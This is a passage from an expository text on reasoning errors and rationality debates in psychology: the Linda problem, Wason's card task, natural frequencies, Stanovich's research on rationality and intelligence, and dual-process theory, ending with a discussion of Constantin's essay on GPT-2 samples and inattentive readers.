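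Cohen's argument does not rule out a faulty competence, but it does mean that a psychologist who marks an answer wrong has to show that the standard is correct and that it applies to the question as the participant understood it.

### What "probable" means in the Linda problem

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that most people do not take "probable" in its mathematical sense when they read about Linda. Dictionaries also list "plausible" and "credible" as meanings of the word. The philosopher Paul Grice held that listeners expect what a speaker tells them to be relevant, and the experimenter has told participants about Linda's degree and her politics. Applying the conjunction rule requires none of this information, so a cooperative listener looks for a meaning of "probable" that uses it.

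Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, then asked them to explain "probability" to an imaginary participant who did not know the German word. Fifteen had broken the conjunction rule, and 12 of those 15 offered no mathematical explanation. In Salzburg, the researchers first asked some students how typical Linda was of each group, which gave her description a use before the question about probability. The error rate fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who thought aloud.

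Wording clearly affects the answers, but the students' explanations of the word justify the usual answer less than they seem to. The most common explanation was "possibility", and "conceivability" was also popular. Neither makes the usual answer right, because anyone who can conceive of a feminist bank teller has conceived of a bank teller. The answer is easier to defend if the word meant "plausible", in the sense of a coherent story. The students also explained the word after answering, and may have chosen a meaning that fitted their answer.

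Errors nearly disappeared when Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked for counts. They described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were both bank tellers and active feminists. None of 20 students broke the rule in one study, and 3 of 23 did in another. Tversky and Kahneman, who had noticed a similar effect in 1983, thought that a group of definite size helped people see that one class includes the other. To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer kept the 200 women but asked for the probability that one of them, chosen at random, was a bank teller. Sixteen of 24 students broke the rule, so specifying a group was not enough to prevent the error. They attributed nearly half of the improvement, though, to asking people for estimates, whereas earlier studies had asked them to rank the statements.

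An experimenter can avoid the word "probable" by asking people to bet. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and told people that they would win $25 if the sequence they chose came up within 20 rolls. The options included RGRRR and GRGRRR. The longer sequence is the shorter one with a G in front, so whenever the longer one appears, the shorter one does too. Yet 65% of one group and 62% of another preferred the longer sequence. Hertwig and Gigerenzer report a suggestion that people thought they were betting on the numbers of reds and greens in any order, which would make the longer option twice as likely as the shorter. That reading is hard to reconcile with instructions about a sequence on successive rolls. If critics may always propose a new reading after seeing the results, no answer could count as an error.

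Ashley Sides and colleagues addressed both kinds of ambiguity in *On the Reality of the Conjunction Fallacy* (2002). They had people bet, and worded the combined statements so that they were unmistakably combinations. People made the conjunction error about as often as when asked about probability.

People may also prefer an informative answer to a safe one. In a problem by Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter, Dorit writes home from an English-speaking country with modern technology and free-roaming wildlife, and participants rank the places where she might be. Forty-three per cent ranked Holland above Europe, though anyone in Holland is also in Europe. Hertwig and Gigerenzer point out that the problem mentions a country, and Europe is not a country.

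The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern turned this idea into a general theory in *Good Guesses*. They argue that people who are guessing trade accuracy against informativeness. "Somewhere on Earth" is sure to be right about Dorit but is uninformative. To apply this to Linda, suppose she has a 5% chance of being a bank teller and a 4% chance of being a feminist bank teller. Suppose also that a correct guess earns 1 point for "bank teller" and 1.5 points for the more specific "feminist bank teller".

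Value of guessing "bank teller" = 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

Value of guessing "feminist bank teller" = 0.04 × 1.5 = 0.06

The less probable statement is the better guess, which explains why a sensible person might be drawn to it. But the experimenter asked which statement was more probable, not which was the better guess. A bet also pays no more when the winning statement is more informative, yet when Bar-Hillel and Neter asked people where they would bet that Dorit was, 37% still put Holland above Europe.

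### An experiment designed by both sides

Hertwig and Kahneman tried to settle part of their disagreement by working together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes this as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree on experiments in advance and a third researcher arbitrates.

Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about whether the error came from the ambiguity of the word "and". "We invited friends and colleagues" refers to everyone in either group, so some people might read "bank tellers and active feminists" the same way and give a larger number than for bank tellers alone. In an earlier study by Hertwig, 30% of the people who judged this phrase asked which meaning he intended. He expected the error to disappear if the question said "bank tellers and are active in the feminist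 movement", while Kahneman expected it to remain.

Each participant estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted a single description. Some participants also had to estimate other categories, such as high-school teachers. The average estimates were:

| Description | With one other category | With no other category | With five other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
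| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

Whenever participants had other categories to estimate, they gave higher numbers for the combination than for bank tellers alone, even with Hertwig's clearer wording. They did the same with "feminist bank tellers," a phrase with no "and" to misread. But when they had nothing else to estimate, the clearer wording removed the error, which Kahneman said was a complete surprise. The story also mattered, since a similar problem about a bohemian called James produced no error under any wording when participants had one other category to estimate.

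Kahneman and Hertwig both concluded that the extra categories lead people to make comparisons. Kahneman thinks comparing encourages people to judge by resemblance, while a single description leaves them free to analyse it. Hertwig suspects that the particular categories distort the estimates. The figure for bank tellers was much lower with five other categories than with none, while the figure for "and are" hardly differed.

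Hertwig also warns against drawing conclusions about rationality from comparisons between groups. Each participant in these experiments saw only one of the two descriptions, so no one gave contradictory answers. In his work with Gigerenzer, the same people estimated both numbers, and few made the error. People seem to understand that a group cannot be smaller than a part of it, but they don't always think of this when they need to.

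### Card choices as a search for information

By the usual standard, the D and the 7 are the right cards to turn over in Wason's card task. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, trace this standard to an outdated philosophy of science, in which researchers test a theory by trying to refute it. They treat the task as a choice of evidence and ask which card would best help someone decide whether every D has a 3 on the back or letters and numbers are unrelated.

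An outbreak of food poisoning shows how this changes the best choice. Of 1,000 wedding guests, 100 ate mussels and 200 fell ill. An investigator considers two hypotheses equally likely: either the mussels made everyone who ate them ill, or they had nothing to do with the outbreak. She can question one guest. The last column below shows how much she can expect the reply to reduce her uncertainty, which starts at one bit.

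| Guest | Equivalent card | She asks about | "Yes" if mussels were the cause | "Yes" if they were not | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ate mussels | D | Illness | 100% | 20% | 0.61 bits |
| Fell ill | 3 | Mussels | 50% | 10% | 0.15 bits |
| Stayed well | 7 | Mussels | 0% | 10% | 0.05 bits |
| Ate no mussels | K | Illness | 11% | 20% | 0.01 bits |

A healthy guest who had eaten mussels would refute the first hypothesis. But 800 guests stayed well, and at most 80 of them ate mussels, so questioning a healthy guest will probably tell the investigator very little. She is better off questioning someone who fell ill. Most of Wason's participants likewise chose the D and the 3, or the D alone. Sick guests are more informative here because mussels and illness are both uncommon. If nearly everyone had eaten mussels and fallen ill, a healthy guest would be more informative.

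Other psychologists disputed the model. Jonathan Evans and David Over called its standard incorrect and said the model could not explain some experimental results. Donald Laming argued that a proper Bayesian analysis agrees with logic. *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996) defends the model's assumptions and modifies it to fit the results.

The instructions in some experiments are harder to reconcile with Oaksford and Chater's account. In a version that Stich describes, the question was only about "these cards", and participants had to name the ones that it was absolutely essential to see. The four cards were the whole population, so the frequency of a letter or number elsewhere made no difference. Students still did badly. When the experimenter uncovered the hidden sides, many agreed that a card they had left out broke the rule, but still insisted that they had not needed to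 see it. Oaksford and Chater may have explained why people tend to choose the 3, but in this version of the task that choice is wrong.

### Natural frequencies and ecological rationality

Gigerenzer calls a strategy ecologically rational if it suits the environment where people use it, and he thinks of this fit as biological adaptation. *Rationality wars epistemological boundaries and the limits of reductionism* explains that the economist Vernon Smith uses the same term for the way markets pool knowledge that no single person has.

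Gigerenzer's approach has had its best-known success with the mammography problem. A doctor who learned only from experience would remember how many patients tested positive and how many of those had cancer. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call such counts natural frequencies. With these counts, finding the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer takes only one division, 8 women with cancer out of 103 who tested positive.

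The doctor can ignore the base rate because her counts already reflect it. Cancer is rare, so few of the positive results come from women who have it. A percentage loses this information. "80% of women with cancer test positive" would be just as true if cancer were common, so the reader has to multiply by the base rate to put it back. A count can have the same problem, since "800 out of every 1,000 women with cancer test positive" is no easier to use than 80%.

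A similar problem shows how much counts can help. Ward Casscells and colleagues asked staff and students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly gives a positive result to 5% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. Only 18% of those asked gave roughly that answer, and 45% said 95%. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby later rewrote the problem with counts, and 76% of their participants solved it. They and Gigerenzer believe the mind evolved to handle counts, because our ancestors met information in the form "3 out of 20" and never as "15%".

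But the two versions also differed in other ways. Cosmides and Tooby stated that the test detects every case of the disease, which the Harvard version left people to assume, and explained that the people tested were chosen by lottery. McDowell and Jacobs found a much smaller gain in their meta-analysis, about 20 percentage points. Counts also require less arithmetic, which could explain an improvement without any evolved mechanism.

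Stich doubts that evolution guarantees good reasoning. Rats that fall ill after eating something with an unfamiliar taste then avoid that taste, even when radiation made them ill. Natural selection could favour this habit even if it were usually mistaken, because eating poison harms a rat far more than missing a harmless meal. A strategy can also fail outside the environment that shaped it. One species of toad learns in a single trial to avoid a noxious millipede, but when an experimenter rolls metal pellets past it, it keeps swallowing them until it is full.

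The toad's way of choosing food presumably works well in the wild, but swallowing pellets is still a mistake. Similarly, a physician may be good at learning from the patients she sees and still misread a test report that uses percentages. If she tells a woman with a 7.8% chance of cancer that the chance is 75%, the woman will be just as frightened whatever caused the error.

### How much do the two sides disagree?

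Gigerenzer (1991) claimed in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* that most so-called errors do not violate probability theory. He argued partly from frequentism, the view that a probability is the share of cases in a class that have some outcome, such as the share of fifty-year-old publicans who die in a given year. Linda is one person, so a strict frequentist would say that "the probability that Linda is a bank teller" has no meaning, and that no answer about it can break the rules of probability.

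Samuels and colleagues reply that the proper response to a meaningless question is confusion. If an experimenter asked "Is Linda taller than?" and insisted on an answer, people would presumably respond at random. But participants in the Linda problem mostly give the same answer, and people often talk about the chances of single events.

They also think that the two sides agree more than their rhetoric suggests. Gigerenzer wants to teach physicians to convert percentages into counts, which can help only if physicians reason worse with percentages. Kahneman and Tversky sometimes wrote as if people had only faulty shortcuts, but in more careful passages they claimed only that people often use them. Both sides therefore accept that people reason well about some problems and make systematic mistakes on others. They still disagree about whether each problem has a single correct answer and whether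 "representativeness" is precise enough to explain anything.

### Which errors remain?

Some apparent errors disappear completely when reinterpreted. Someone who took "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean everyone in either group was right to give a larger number. Someone who named a country because the problem mentioned one answered sensibly. An investigator who questions sick wedding guests before healthy ones is following good evidence, even though the equivalent choice of cards looks like a mistake in logic.

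People make the Linda error less often when the question is clearer, but they still make it when they bet and when the wording contains no "and". Giving the numbers as counts helps people with the mammography problem, though most still get it wrong.

Such objections barely apply to other errors. These include the bat-and-ball error, the bet on the longer sequence of reds and greens, and the card choices of people who know that the rule concerns only the four cards in front of them. Base-rate neglect also appears in a problem that needs no calculation. In 1973 Kahneman and Tversky gave people a short description of a man called Dick, written to reveal nothing about his job. They told one group that the description was drawn at random from descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another group that the numbers were reversed. The chance that Dick was an engineer was therefore 30% for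 one group and 70% for the other, but the median answer in both was 50%.

People also hold on to beliefs after losing the evidence for them. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and a colleague asked people to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones, and told them as they worked that they were doing well, badly or about average. The researchers then revealed that they had chosen this feedback beforehand, and showed each person the instruction sheet that had assigned it. Those told they were doing well still rated their own ability higher than the others rated theirs.

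## Do more intelligent people make fewer errors?

Stanovich (1999) points out that some people give the right answer even on problems that most people get wrong. If these are mostly people who do well on intelligence tests, reasoning errors may be another sign of limited cognitive ability. If not, the errors come from something that the tests don't measure.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has long argued that intelligence tests miss much of rationality. In *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West (2014) complain that the tests leave out part of thinking itself. Common IQ tests do not check whether people ignore base rates, overrate their own knowledge or give too much weight to short-term rewards. Stanovich and West observe that other critics usually object to the absence of empathy, motivation or social skill instead.

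### Three parts of the mind

Stanovich starts from the distinction between fast thinking, which is automatic, and deliberate thinking, which is slower and depends on working memory. He then divides deliberate thinking into a capacity and a disposition, which gives his model three parts:

- The autonomous mind produces quick responses without effort, such as "10 cents" for the price of the ball.
- The algorithmic mind is the capacity to hold back a quick response and sustain deliberate thought. It lets a person reason about an imagined situation without confusing it with what she believes.
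- The reflective mind consists of a person's goals and habits of thought, including her disposition to start deliberating in the first place.

On this model, intelligence tests mainly measure the algorithmic mind. Someone taking an IQ test knows that the questions are hard and that she should concentrate, so her score indicates how well she thinks when she tries, but not how often she would try without being asked.

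Good reasoning also requires mindware, the psychologist David Perkins's term for learned rules and strategies. Suppose you ask three people for the chance of rolling two sixes with two dice. The first says "1 in 12" without thinking. The second loses her place while working it out. The third thinks carefully but can't reach the answer, 1 in 36, because she never learned to multiply the chances of independent events. Only the second fails because of limits in the capacity that intelligence tests measure. Stanovich and West give astrology as an example of a learned belief that does harm.

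Missing mindware may explain some errors on the Linda problem. In *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) tested 1,706 people on problems of this kind and suggested that some of those who fail may not know the conjunction rule.

Stanovich coined the word "dysrationalia" for the inability to think and act rationally despite adequate intelligence. He modelled it on dyslexia, a reading difficulty that does not come from low intelligence. An accountant who understands compound interest but keeps an expensive credit-card debt would be a mild case. The existence of such people doesn't establish that rationality is a separate capacity, because whenever two tests correlate imperfectly, some people do well on one and badly on the other. Some people with large vocabularies, for example, are poor at reading maps.

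### Which errors go with lower ability?

Stanovich and West compared university students' performance on reasoning tasks with their scores on the SAT, an American college admission test that the researchers used to measure cognitive ability. They ran one experiment with about 180 students and another with about 530. A correlation of 1 would mean that reasoning scores rose exactly in step with SAT scores, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they had no such relationship. In the results below, a higher correlation means that students with higher SAT scores had a stronger tendency to reason better.

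| Task | What a good reasoner does | About 180 students | About 530 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | Judges whether the conclusion follows, not whether it is believable | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Wason's cards | Picks the cards that could break the rule | 0.39 | not tested |
| Statistical reasoning | Trusts a large survey over one friend's story | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Evaluating arguments | Sets aside her own opinion | 0.36 | 0.37 |
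| Judging whether two things are related | Uses all four cells of a two-by-two table | not tested | 0.24 |
| Testing a hypothesis | Changes one thing at a time | not tested | 0.22 |
| "If only" thinking | Does not condemn a decision because a better outcome is easy to imagine | not tested | 0.21 |
| Outcome bias | Judges a decision by what was known, not by how it turned out | not tested | 0.17 |
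| All seven tasks in the second experiment | | | 0.55 |

More able students made fewer errors on every task, but most of the correlations were modest. Ability was almost unrelated to other biases. More able students were about as overconfident in their knowledge as the rest, and just as likely to overestimate how many people shared their opinions.

In an interview with Hale (2010), Stanovich's research group explained why they call such correlations "surprisingly low". Other mental tests correlate positively with one another, many of them strongly, so psychologists would expect tests of reasoning to do the same.

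Scores on the tasks also correlated with each other. Hitchcock (2000), reviewing this work, reports that scores on four types of reasoning test were related in every pairing except one. So at least some errors come from lasting differences between people. If all errors were momentary lapses, a student who got the card task wrong would be no more likely than anyone else to get a syllogism wrong.

Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, estimated the correlation between the abilities underlying test scores, using a form of factor analysis that separates what several tests have in common from the noise in each. They tested 331 people aged 18 to 35 in Atlanta, about half of whom had never been to college. Ten tests measured cognitive ability, and three measured rationality: the card task, a set of problems like Linda,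 and a set in which a stereotype conflicts with a base rate. The correlation between the two underlying factors was 0.54. A model that treated them as a single factor fitted the data significantly worse.

A broader test of rationality gave a higher correlation. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published the 20-part test in *The Rationality Quotient* (2016), and Burgoyne and colleagues report that it correlated at 0.695 with a short ability test of antonyms, analogies and a word checklist.

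These correlations still allow many exceptions. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 means that someone of above-average ability has about a 68% chance of being above average in rationality. At 0.695 the chance is about 74%. At 0.20, which is typical of the weaker tasks in the table, it is 56%, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

### Noisy tests and narrow samples

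The correlations for single tasks are low partly because the tasks are poor measuring instruments. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that isn't noise. Noise weakens any correlation according to a standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first test × reliability of second test)

In Burgoyne and colleagues' data, the stereotype problems had a reliability of 0.46, and Raven's matrices, a test of completing visual patterns, had a reliability of 0.81. Even if the two tests measured exactly the same thing, they could not be expected to correlate above about 0.61, the square root of 0.46 × 0.81. The observed correlation was 0.33, and dividing it by 0.61 to correct for this unreliability gives 0.54. The same correction raises the card task's correlation with Raven's matrices only from 0.19 to 0.26. The card task was so hard that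 people solved fewer than one problem in ten on average, which makes it a poor measure of differences between them.

Combining tasks reduces noise because chance errors on one tend to cancel out those on another. This helps explain why Stanovich and West's combined score correlated at 0.55 with the SAT, although no single task in that experiment correlated above 0.41.

Testing only university students also lowers correlations. Universities admit few people with low scores, and a relationship is harder to detect over a narrow range. Height matters a great deal in basketball, for example, but it predicts less about who scores most among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall. Stanovich and West's single-task correlations therefore understate how much ability matters in the general population. Stanovich and West reply that even after correction for both problems, the correlations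 are low enough that many intelligent people could still be irrational. Burgoyne and colleagues' figure of 0.54 supports them, since it comes from a wider sample and a method that removes noise.

### What else makes people rational?

Attention control seems to explain part of the link between ability and rationality. Burgoyne and colleagues measured it with several tasks. In one, an asterisk flashes on one side of a screen and the participant must look the other way to catch a letter. Attention control correlated with rationality at 0.49. Working memory correlated with rationality at 0.44, but once the researchers accounted for attention control, the correlation fell to 0.10, which they could not distinguish from zero. This fits Stanovich's idea that a reasoner has to hold back her first response. It also suggests that remembering the details of a problem matters less than resisting the tempting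 answer.

Scores on the three rationality tests were still correlated after Burgoyne and colleagues controlled for general intelligence. This is better evidence for a separate capacity than examples of intelligent people acting foolishly. But the correlation came mostly from the Linda-type problems and the stereotype problems, which both require people to compare probabilities, and the card task contributed little. The correlation could reflect knowledge of probability, and the researchers acknowledge that a shared question format might have inflated it.

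Stanovich expects the disposition to deliberate to explain much of the variation in rationality that ability does not. But it adds little when researchers measure it by asking people about their habits of thought. In one study that Burgoyne and colleagues describe, it explained 3% of the variation in rationality beyond what SAT scores explained. Frederick's three-question test does better. According to *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, it explained substantial additional variation after statistical control for the other measures. Toplak, West and Stanovich think this is because the test measures what people do instead of what they say about themselves. That is plausible, since people who rarely reflect may be unaware of it. Still, the bat-and-ball problem has a tempting wrong answer, so its success at predicting errors on similar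 problems is less impressive than it looks. Nor does that success show whether the cause is a disposition, a skill or a piece of mindware.

Evidence from outside the laboratory gives some independent support. Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found that people who did badly on a test of decision-making reported more bad outcomes in their lives, even after the researchers allowed for differences in fluid reasoning.

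### When abler people give the "wrong" answer

Burgoyne and colleagues dropped a fourth rationality test because people with higher ability gave answers further from the correct ones. Stanovich and West had found the same thing in 1998. In one problem from the dropped test, 1% of people have skin cancer, and a test for it is right 99.5% of the time, whether or not the patient has the disease. A patient who tests positive has a 67% chance of having cancer.

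The results could mean that rationality is not a single ability, or that the questions were bad. Some questions left out the false-positive rate, which is needed to calculate the answer.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky suggested in 1974 that people's understanding could help test a normative standard. If people who understand a principle better are more likely to accept it, those who reject it have probably misunderstood it. If better understanding doesn't make people more likely to accept it, the principle itself becomes doubtful. Slovic and Tversky tested a principle of decision theory that people should ignore any circumstance in which all their options would have the same outcome. After reading arguments for and against the principle, participants were no more likely to accept it than before.

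*Who uses base rates and P(D/~H)?* (Stanovich and West, 1998) reports two experiments, with more than 900 people, on who considers the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were false, such as the 9.6% chance that a healthy woman tests positive in the mammography problem. People who used this probability properly scored higher on tests of cognitive ability and reasoned better on other tasks. This counts against the suggestion that people who ignore it are following some better standard. However, people with higher ability are more likely to have studied statistics, so their agreement with statisticians may only mean that they remember what they were taught.

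### Seeing one version or both

Some of the best-known reasoning errors no longer correlate with cognitive ability when each person sees only one version of a problem. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) report seven studies in which many biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. These biases included the conjunction effect, base-rate neglect, framing effects (choosing differently when the same options are described in different words) and the sunk-cost effect (continuing something because one has already paid for it).

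In Hertwig and Kahneman's joint experiments on the Linda problem, each person judged only one of the two descriptions. With only one to judge, an intelligent participant gets no hint that a comparison is involved, so she has no reason to think of the conjunction rule. If she saw both descriptions, she might notice that one includes the other.

In a further experiment, Stanovich and West found that more intelligent people did avoid certain errors. These included belief bias, which is accepting an argument because its conclusion is believable, and matching bias, which leads people to choose the cards named in Wason's rule. A third was denominator neglect. For example, people may choose to draw from a bowl with 8 winning beans in 100 rather than one with 1 in 10, because 8 is more than 1. Both bowls are in view, and anyone who compares the fractions can see that the second is better.

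Stanovich and West conclude that ability helps when a task contains a cue that the first response needs checking. This fits their model, which distinguishes noticing the need to think from being able to do it. Kahneman has remarked that much of life resembles an experiment in which each person sees only one version. For example, a patient hears either that an operation has a 90% survival rate or that it has a 10% death rate, but rarely both. If Kahneman is right, ability may protect people from errors less in daily life than on a test.

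But these studies are also less able to detect a link with ability. When people see both versions, researchers can score how biased each person was. When each person sees only one, researchers can measure bias only as a gap between groups, so they have to test whether that gap is smaller among abler people. Detecting a difference between two gaps requires far more participants than detecting a single gap, so these studies could easily miss a small advantage for abler people.

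### Bias towards one's own side

Myside bias, the tendency to judge or produce evidence in favour of what one already believes, is the reasoning error with the strongest case for being independent of intelligence. In the 1980s, Perkins found that more intelligent people could think of more arguments about an issue, but the extra arguments mostly supported their own position.

Toplak and Stanovich later asked students to write down arguments for and against making students pay the full cost of their university education. Students then paid about $3,500 a year, and taxpayers paid the other $8,500. On issues like this one, students gave more arguments for their own side than for the other, and more able students were just as one-sided as the rest.

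In another experiment, Stanovich and West told some participants that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and asked whether the United States should ban it. About 78% said yes. They gave others the same figure for an American car, the Ford Explorer, for which it was real, and asked whether Germany should ban it. Only 51% said yes. Participants above the median in cognitive ability showed as large a gap as those below it. Some of the gap may not be bias, since people could reasonably feel less entitled to say what Germany should ban, but that wouldn't explain why ability made no difference.

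Stanovich and West also examined 15 beliefs that varied with people's own circumstances. Smokers, for example, were less willing than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. The gap between such groups was no smaller among more able students for any of the 15 beliefs.

Unreliable measurement is a serious worry here too. Own-side bias is often measured by subtracting one score from another, such as the number of arguments against from the number for. This removes much of what the scores share and leaves the noise. If each count has a reliability of 0.80 and the two correlate at 0.60, the reliability of the difference is (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.50. With an ability test of reliability 0.85, a true correlation of 0.30 would then show up as about 0.20, and a study of 100 people would fail to detect it roughly half the time. This could explain a few of the missing correlations.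 It doesn't explain the results for the 15 beliefs well, because a real advantage for more intelligent people should still have made the gap smaller on most of them, even with noisy scores.

Whether more intelligent people make fewer errors seems to depend more on the instructions than on the topic. For example, the conclusion of the argument "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk." is false, but it follows from the premises. In tasks like this, experimenters tell people to assume that the premises are true and to ignore what they know about whales, and more intelligent people are better at doing so. In studies of own-side bias, experimenters don't tell people to set their opinions aside, and more intelligent people don't do so unprompted.

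Some researchers have even claimed that ability makes people more partisan. In a 2017 study, Dan Kahan and colleagues showed Americans a small table of results that was easy to misread. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers interpreted it better. When it was about gun control, they interpreted it better mainly if the right answer suited their politics, and the political divide was wider among them than among people who were poor with numbers. Attempts to repeat this result have had mixed success at best. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro and colleagues found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans. The evidence that ability fails to reduce own-side bias is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes the bias worse.

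A related claim is that intelligent people are especially blind to their own biases. Most people think they are less biased than others, and a 2012 study by Richard West and colleagues found this tendency stronger in people who scored higher on measures of cognitive sophistication. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) describes two experiments with 1,057 people, who also thought they were less biased than others. The best-supported explanation was how people interpret the experimenter's questions, not their ability.

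### From correlations to general intelligence

Like IQ scores, these correlations measure how people differ, so they cannot show that human beings lack an ability. In Burgoyne and colleagues' study, people solved an average of 2.3 out of seven Linda-type problems, fewer than the 3.5 expected from guessing between the two options. That average is evidence of a systematic error. The correlation of 0.39 between scores on these problems and on Raven's matrices shows only that people who scored higher on the matrices tended to make the error less often.

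On every task in the table above, some students whose ability was below their university's average gave the right answer, so the correlation doesn't mean that only very able people can solve these problems. Stanovich and West infer that limits on mental capacity are "far from absolute", at least for students. People with higher ability do have some advantages besides capacity. For instance, *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues, 2018) reports that they are more likely to have a correct first intuition.

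A missing correlation with intelligence is, by itself, even weaker evidence that a test measures a separate mental capacity, because random scores wouldn't correlate with intelligence either. The case for treating rationality as partly separate therefore rests mainly on the correlation of 0.54 between underlying factors, which is adjusted for measurement noise, and on the repeated findings about own-side bias.

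Even if rationality is partly separate from cognitive ability, whether reasoning errors count against people's intelligence depends on how intelligence is defined. If "intelligence" means what IQ tests measure, the errors count only against people's rationality. On a definition like Legg and Hutter's, they also count against intelligence, because choosing well is part of achieving one's goals. Stanovich and West point out that many definitions of intelligence include good decision-making, although the tests leave it out. On those definitions, a person who can reason well but seldom thinks to do so is less intelligent than her IQ suggests.

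## Are fast and deliberate thinking two different kinds of thinking?

Many psychologists, including Stanovich, divide thinking into a fast type (Type 1) and a deliberate type (Type 2). Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularized this idea, known as dual-process theory. In the best-known version, people make reasoning errors when deliberate thinking fails to correct a fast answer. If people can reason only by thinking deliberately, they might be generally intelligent only while they deliberate.

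### What defines the two types

Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend the division between fast and deliberate thinking. They define it more narrowly than popular accounts, which describe fast thinking as quick, unconscious and biased, and deliberate thinking as slow, conscious and correct. In their definition, fast thinking is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever something triggers it, and it does not need working memory. For example, someone who reads English cannot see the word "dog" without reading it. Deliberate thinking needs working memory and allows people to reason about imagined situations. A woman wondering whether to move to Leeds can picture the journey to work without believing that she already lives there.

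| | Fast thinking (Type 1) | Deliberate thinking (Type 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Runs by itself once triggered; does not need working memory | Needs working memory; supports reasoning about imagined situations |
| Features that often go with it | Quick, unconscious, unrelated to cognitive ability, biased answers | Slow, conscious, related to cognitive ability, correct answers |

Running differs from walking in a similar way, because both feet are off the ground for part of each stride. Runners are usually faster, but a jogger who is slower than a brisk walker is still running. Likewise, fast thinking can be right, as when an adult adds 2 and 2, and deliberate thinking can be wrong, as when a gambler spends months working out a system for beating roulette.

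Evans and Stanovich avoid the popular names "System 1" and "System 2" because fast thinking includes many different processes, such as emotional reactions and well-practised skills. They also distinguish types of thinking from styles. Styles vary by degree, since a person can deliberate more or less carefully, but Evans and Stanovich think the two types differ in kind.

Theorists disagree about how the types work together. Steven Sloman thinks that they run side by side and compete. Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman think that fast thinking proposes an answer and deliberate thinking sometimes intervenes. On their account, a person solves the bat-and-ball problem roughly as follows:

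1. She reads "$1.10" and "$1.00 more", and fast thinking splits the total into $1.00 and 10 cents.
2. The answer feels right. The more confident she is, the less likely she is to reconsider it.
3. If she does reconsider, she checks the answer against the question and finds that it doesn't fit.
4. She rejects 10 cents and works out the correct price.

On this account, people who never get past the second step answer "10 cents", and even people who answer correctly normally think of the wrong answer first.

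### Are people intelligent when they are not concentrating?

In her 2019 essay *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Sarah Constantin drew a conclusion about intelligence from a similar division. OpenAI had just published text samples from GPT-2, an early large language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text). The samples looked like ordinary news stories, press releases and homework when Constantin skimmed them, but she noticed absurdities when she concentrated. In one story, a species of unicorn named after its "distinctive horn" had four horns. In an imitation of *The Lord of the Rings*, the morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk. Some of her acquaintances found nothing wrong with the samples even when looking for mistakes.

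Constantin connects this with the economist Robin Hanson's idea of "babbling", talk that relies on knowing which words usually go together. After marking student essays for eighteen years, Hanson thought that the median student learned little more than such associations. When the associations suggested a different answer from the one a real understanding of the subject would give, most students got it wrong. Similarly, when Constantin interviewed job applicants, nearly all seemed bright, but most could not solve a simple maths problem, and those who could had not seemed any brighter in conversation.

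Constantin's evidence is informal. OpenAI had picked out good samples, and she relied mainly on her own reactions. When readers commented that they could easily tell from conversation how clever someone was, she replied that she had probably assumed her experience was more universal than it is. Still, it is plausible that inattentive readers miss absurdities. A sample about Spanish history, which interested her, struck her as obvious nonsense, while one about video games, which bored her, looked fine.

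Constantin's conclusion about intelligence doesn't follow from this. She wrote in a reply to a reader that unfocused people are probably "doing something very similar to a bot". But someone who fails to notice nonsense while reading carelessly doesn't necessarily produce it. Another reader objected that GPT-2 contradicts itself in ways that people rarely do, even online. Someone chatting absent-mindedly about a holiday seldom says that she swam in the sea every morning and then that the town was a day's drive from the coast.

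Hanson's students are weak evidence too. One of Constantin's readers suggested that students bluff because they expect that understanding the subject deeply would take more effort than it is worth. If so, their answers reflect what they chose to learn rather than what they could have learned.

The essay's title also confuses competence with performance, since Constantin found the four-horned unicorn as soon as she concentrated. She could reply that people on autopilot are at least not using their general intelligence. That would be true if fast thinking could only match patterns and all reasoning required effort. She believes roughly this, and psychologists have tested a version of it.

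### Two answers to each problem

Suppose someone picks a person at random from a group of 995 engineers and 5 professional boxers, and all you know about him is that he is strong. Most people say he is more likely to be a boxer than an engineer, but the group has 199 times as many engineers. Boxer would be the better guess only if boxers were more than 199 times as likely as engineers to be strong.

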